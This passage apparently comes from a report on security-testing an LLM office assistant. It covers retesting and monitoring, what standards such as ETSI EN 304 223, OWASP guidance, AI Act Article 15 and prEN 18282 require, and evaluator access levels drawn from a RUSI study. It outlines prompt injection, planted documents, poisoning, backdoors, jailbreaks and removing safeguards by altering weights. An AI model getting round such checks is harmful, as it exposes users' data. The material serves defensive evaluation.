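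| New permission check | Proof and direct requests to the check | The model's rate of unauthorised requests |
| Addition to the allow-list | Review of what the new recipient could receive | Proof, which now covers the longer list |
| Update to a library or serving engine | Code analysis, fuzzing and a sample of behavioural attacks | Proof, if the check doesn't use the updated code |

A company may have reason to test again even if it has changed nothing itself. If researchers publish a new kind of attack, or the provider of a rented model updates it, the old success rate may no longer be reliable.

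Monitoring can help detect such changes. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend watching for minor failures that may give warning of a serious one. For a self-driving car, this might mean counting how often it comes within a metre of a pedestrian. The office assistant's developers could count the requests that the permission check blocks. No document leaves the company when a request is blocked, but a rise from the usual two a month to 40 in a week means that either someone is attacking the assistant or the model has started to behave differently. In both cases, the evaluator should repeat the behavioural tests, especially those with permitted recipients, because the check won't stop messages to them.

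## What do standards require, and what access do evaluators get?

The evaluator estimated that about 10 in 10,000 attacks on the office assistant would produce a harmful message to a permitted address. The main documents on AI security give a lot of guidance on what to test and record, but they mostly leave the company or its evaluator to decide whether a rate like this is low enough.

### Which documents are binding

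ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is a European standard for AI systems that organisations intend to deploy. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Following it is voluntary for companies unless a contract or regulation requires it. The standard's entry in the Estonian catalogue, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU law connected with it. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (TR 104 128, 2025) gives optional examples of how to meet each requirement, but ETSI wrote them for an earlier version of the requirements.

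TS 42119-2, a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025), is also voluntary. It adapts the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series of software-testing standards to AI systems. OWASP's testing guidance has no legal force either, though a customer could require it in a contract.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is law, but companies don't have to comply with it yet. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The office assistant probably isn't high-risk, but it could become so if the company used it to rank applications. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU product-safety law already covers.

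CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing a more detailed standard to support Article 15. If the European Commission accepts the final version and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow the standard will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The current draft, prEN 18282, carries a warning not to refer to it as a European Standard (CEN-CENELEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). The public enquiry ran until 15 July 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a page from DIN, the German standards institute.

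The remaining steps may be quicker than usual. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure that lets standards for the AI Act skip the final vote if the enquiry result is positive. Comments from the enquiry are then held for the next version. If CEN and CENELEC use the measure here, the first edition could contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

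### What they ask for

| Document | Code | Model behaviour | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Secure software supply chain; no unnecessary permissions | Security tests before release and before deployment | Records of where public training data came from |
| OWASP | Ordinary security tests of tools and document-handling code | Prompt injection by every route, in single messages and long conversations | Tests with planted, forged and deleted documents |
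| AI Act, Article 15 | Resilience against attacks that exploit the system's weaknesses | Measures against adversarial examples and leaks | Measures against poisoned data and tampered pretrained components |
| prEN 18282 (draft) | AI-specific weaknesses only | Adversarial, confidentiality and red-team tests | Tests of resistance to poisoning |

ETSI requires ("shall") developers to make sure that every system they release has had security testing, and operators to test a system before deploying it. The company with the office assistant is both a developer and an operator, because it built the software and uses it. ETSI only recommends ("should") independent testers, so a company could meet every testing requirement using only its own staff. ETSI also only recommends new security tests after a major update, which is weak given NIST's advice to keep searching for new attacks.

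The standard requires the company to repeat evaluations of the downloaded model, so it can't rely on the publisher's results alone. If the publisher has documented the model poorly, the company may still use it, but must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add protective controls. The permission check would be one such control.

ETSI also requires developers to record how they obtained public training data, and recommends noting each page's address and the time of collection. These records contain much less than a full bill of materials, but they also help developers check whether a model was trained on a web page reported as poisoned. The company benefits only if the model's publisher keeps such records, and a publisher can ignore the standard.

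ETSI's requirements name few specific tests, although its earlier report on security testing describes many methods. OWASP gives much more specific advice. It recommends testing long conversations separately, because a model that refuses an attacker's first message may comply by the tenth. It tells testers to plant documents using the same access that a real attacker would have, such as permission to edit a wiki. It also tells them to delete a document and check that the search no longer returns it, since a copy may remain in the index. It recommends checking whether urgent wording or too many requests make the people who approve actions less careful.

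ISO/IEC instead tells evaluators to choose tests according to risk. For the office assistant, that would justify far more work on the code that sends messages than on the code that formats a sales report.

The draft European standard lists separate tests for several kinds of attack, and covers when to repeat them and how much knowledge to assume the attacker has. But it leaves out conventional cybersecurity, as DIN notes, so a company could follow it fully and still have a serious bug in the library that opens email attachments. Its clause on threats to generative AI is about a page long, compared with about two for data poisoning, although some of its other clauses would also apply to the office assistant.

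### Who decides whether a system passes

The ETSI standard sets no pass threshold, so an evaluator could either approve or reject an assistant that sends 10 harmful messages in 10,000 attacks without contradicting it. ETSI has planned a companion specification, TS 104 216, for assessing whether a system meets the requirements. The specification was still in development in January 2026, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, an article from the British trade association techUK.

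Article 15 has no number either. It says only that the protection must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks.

Under OWASP's guidance on prompt injection, a system fails if the possible harm is unacceptable given how likely an attacker is to present the input. The system may still pass if an attack succeeds but sets off an alarm in time for staff to respond. OWASP warns evaluators not to dismiss a severe outcome just because it was rare in the tests. This is sensible, but two competent evaluators could apply it to the same rate of 10 in 10,000 tests and disagree, because one might be picturing an embarrassing message to a colleague and the other a criminal's bank details reaching the accounts department.

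Under OWASP, testers have to decide in advance how much they will cover and report every threat they didn't test as a finding. This offers some protection against a convenient verdict. A company can still accept a risk that nobody examined, but its report will show that it did so.

The draft European standard may go further. It has a clause on acceptance criteria, and DIN says the standard provides "objective criteria" for judging whether a protective measure is adequate. These could be numerical limits or something much weaker, such as a rule that a company must set its own limit before testing begins.

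### What each kind of access allows

Whatever the standard, an evaluator can carry out only the tests that her access allows.

| Access | What an outside evaluator can do | What she still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Interface alone | Send hostile inputs and count successes | Tell whether the model or a hidden filter stopped an attack |
| Weights | Run unlimited private tests, calculate gradients, scan for simple backdoors, retrain a copy | Find flaws in the surrounding software, or rule out every backdoor |
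| Source code and configuration | Trace untrusted data, fuzz the code, prove a permission check, read the system prompt | Predict how the model will respond to an email |
| Training-data records | Check for known poisoned sources and look for likely triggers | Show that the remaining data are harmless |

The office assistant's evaluator has fairly good access. The company downloaded the model's weights and wrote much of the code itself, so she can examine both. She lacks only the publisher's training records. If the company rented a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private, she could reach the model only through its interface, but she could still examine the company's own code.

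### The Royal United Services Institute's study of access

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) examines how outside evaluators get access to the most capable closed models. The study, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, draws on three workshops and discussions with 39 experts. Google, which develops such models, supported the project.

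The study found no shared international standard for access. Developers decide case by case, security expectations are inconsistent, and the terms for different levels of access vary. Two evaluators who both report "adequate access" may therefore have seen very different things. In the EU, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI promise outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but the code doesn't define how much is sufficient.

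To make agreements easier to compare, Hurel and colleagues suggest that everyone use a common set of levels, such as these three from earlier research:

- **AL1, or black-box access.** The evaluator can question the model and read its answers, with only basic documentation.
- **AL2, or grey-box access.** She also gets some internal information, such as the probability of each output token, and may be able to fine-tune the model.
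- **AL3, or white-box access.** She gets the weights, training data and detailed development documents.

These levels would be an improvement, but they describe access to a model better than access to a whole system. The study's list of what evaluators might need includes system prompts, filters and server details, but not the source code of the software around the model. An evaluator could have every item on the list and still be unable to check the code that decides whether a message leaves the company. The levels also fit downloaded models poorly, since the office assistant's evaluator has the weights, which belong to AL3, but not the training data. (The study covers only closed models.)

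RUSI's commentary *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes access for independent evaluators from access for governments and for security researchers who use models defensively. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the US government finalised its voluntary tests in August 2026. These tests measure how well models can hack, which is a different question from whether a system is secure.

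### Why evaluators want more access and developers restrict it

Evaluators want more access partly because outputs alone give little idea of how close a model came to failing. Suppose a model refuses a hostile request. With AL2 access, the evaluator might see that the first word of the refusal had a probability of 51% and the first word of a helpful answer 48%, which would show her where to concentrate her attacks. With AL1 access, this refusal looks the same as one whose first word had a probability of 99.9%.

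Testers who have access only to a model's interface can try a limited number of inputs, and their choice may be biased. They may misjudge why the model behaved as it did, because they don't know how it works. Evaluators sometimes need a version of the model without its usual safeguards, to learn what it could do if an attacker got past them.

Developers worry that an evaluator, or someone who breaks into the evaluator's systems, will steal a model that cost a great deal to build. They also worry that people will reverse-engineer their methods or tamper with the model. Another obstacle is that many developers have no established procedure for sharing this information.

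These are good reasons for caution, but a developer who expects an embarrassing result could give the same ones. An outsider can't easily tell the two motives apart, which is a strong argument for agreeing on the rules before anyone asks for access.

### Risks that access creates

Hurel and colleagues rate how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. They rate reading a model's internals, including its weights, as carrying a high risk of theft and accidental exposure. Permission to change the weights is the most dangerous kind of access overall, because an attacker could use it to remove safeguards or plant a backdoor. Access to training data carries a high risk of revealing how the developer built the model.

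In early 2023, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers, and the complete weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. People can also copy some of a model's abilities using only its interface. In 2025, OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have sent its models huge numbers of automated questions and trained its own models on the answers.

Test results need protection too. If a report on the office assistant includes the emails that successfully attacked it, anyone who steals the report could use those emails, at least until the developers fix the faults.

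The ratings are expert judgements, which the researchers call indicative. They acknowledge that some threats are hypothetical and that their examples don't all come from evaluations. They rate questioning a model through its interface as a high risk for jailbreaks, but customers can also question a released model. An evaluator therefore adds much less to that risk than the rating suggests, unless the developer gives her an unreleased version or one without safeguards.

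The study proposes protections that would still allow detailed testing. An evaluator could work with the weights inside a secure environment that prevents her from copying them out. Her password would expire when the evaluation ends. The developer could log her sessions and review her questions for signs that she is trying to copy the model.

Before agreeing to logging, evaluators should consider that a developer who can read all their tests could train the model on them, which causes the same problem as training on published attacks. To prevent this, an independent party could hold the logs and open them only if it suspects misuse.
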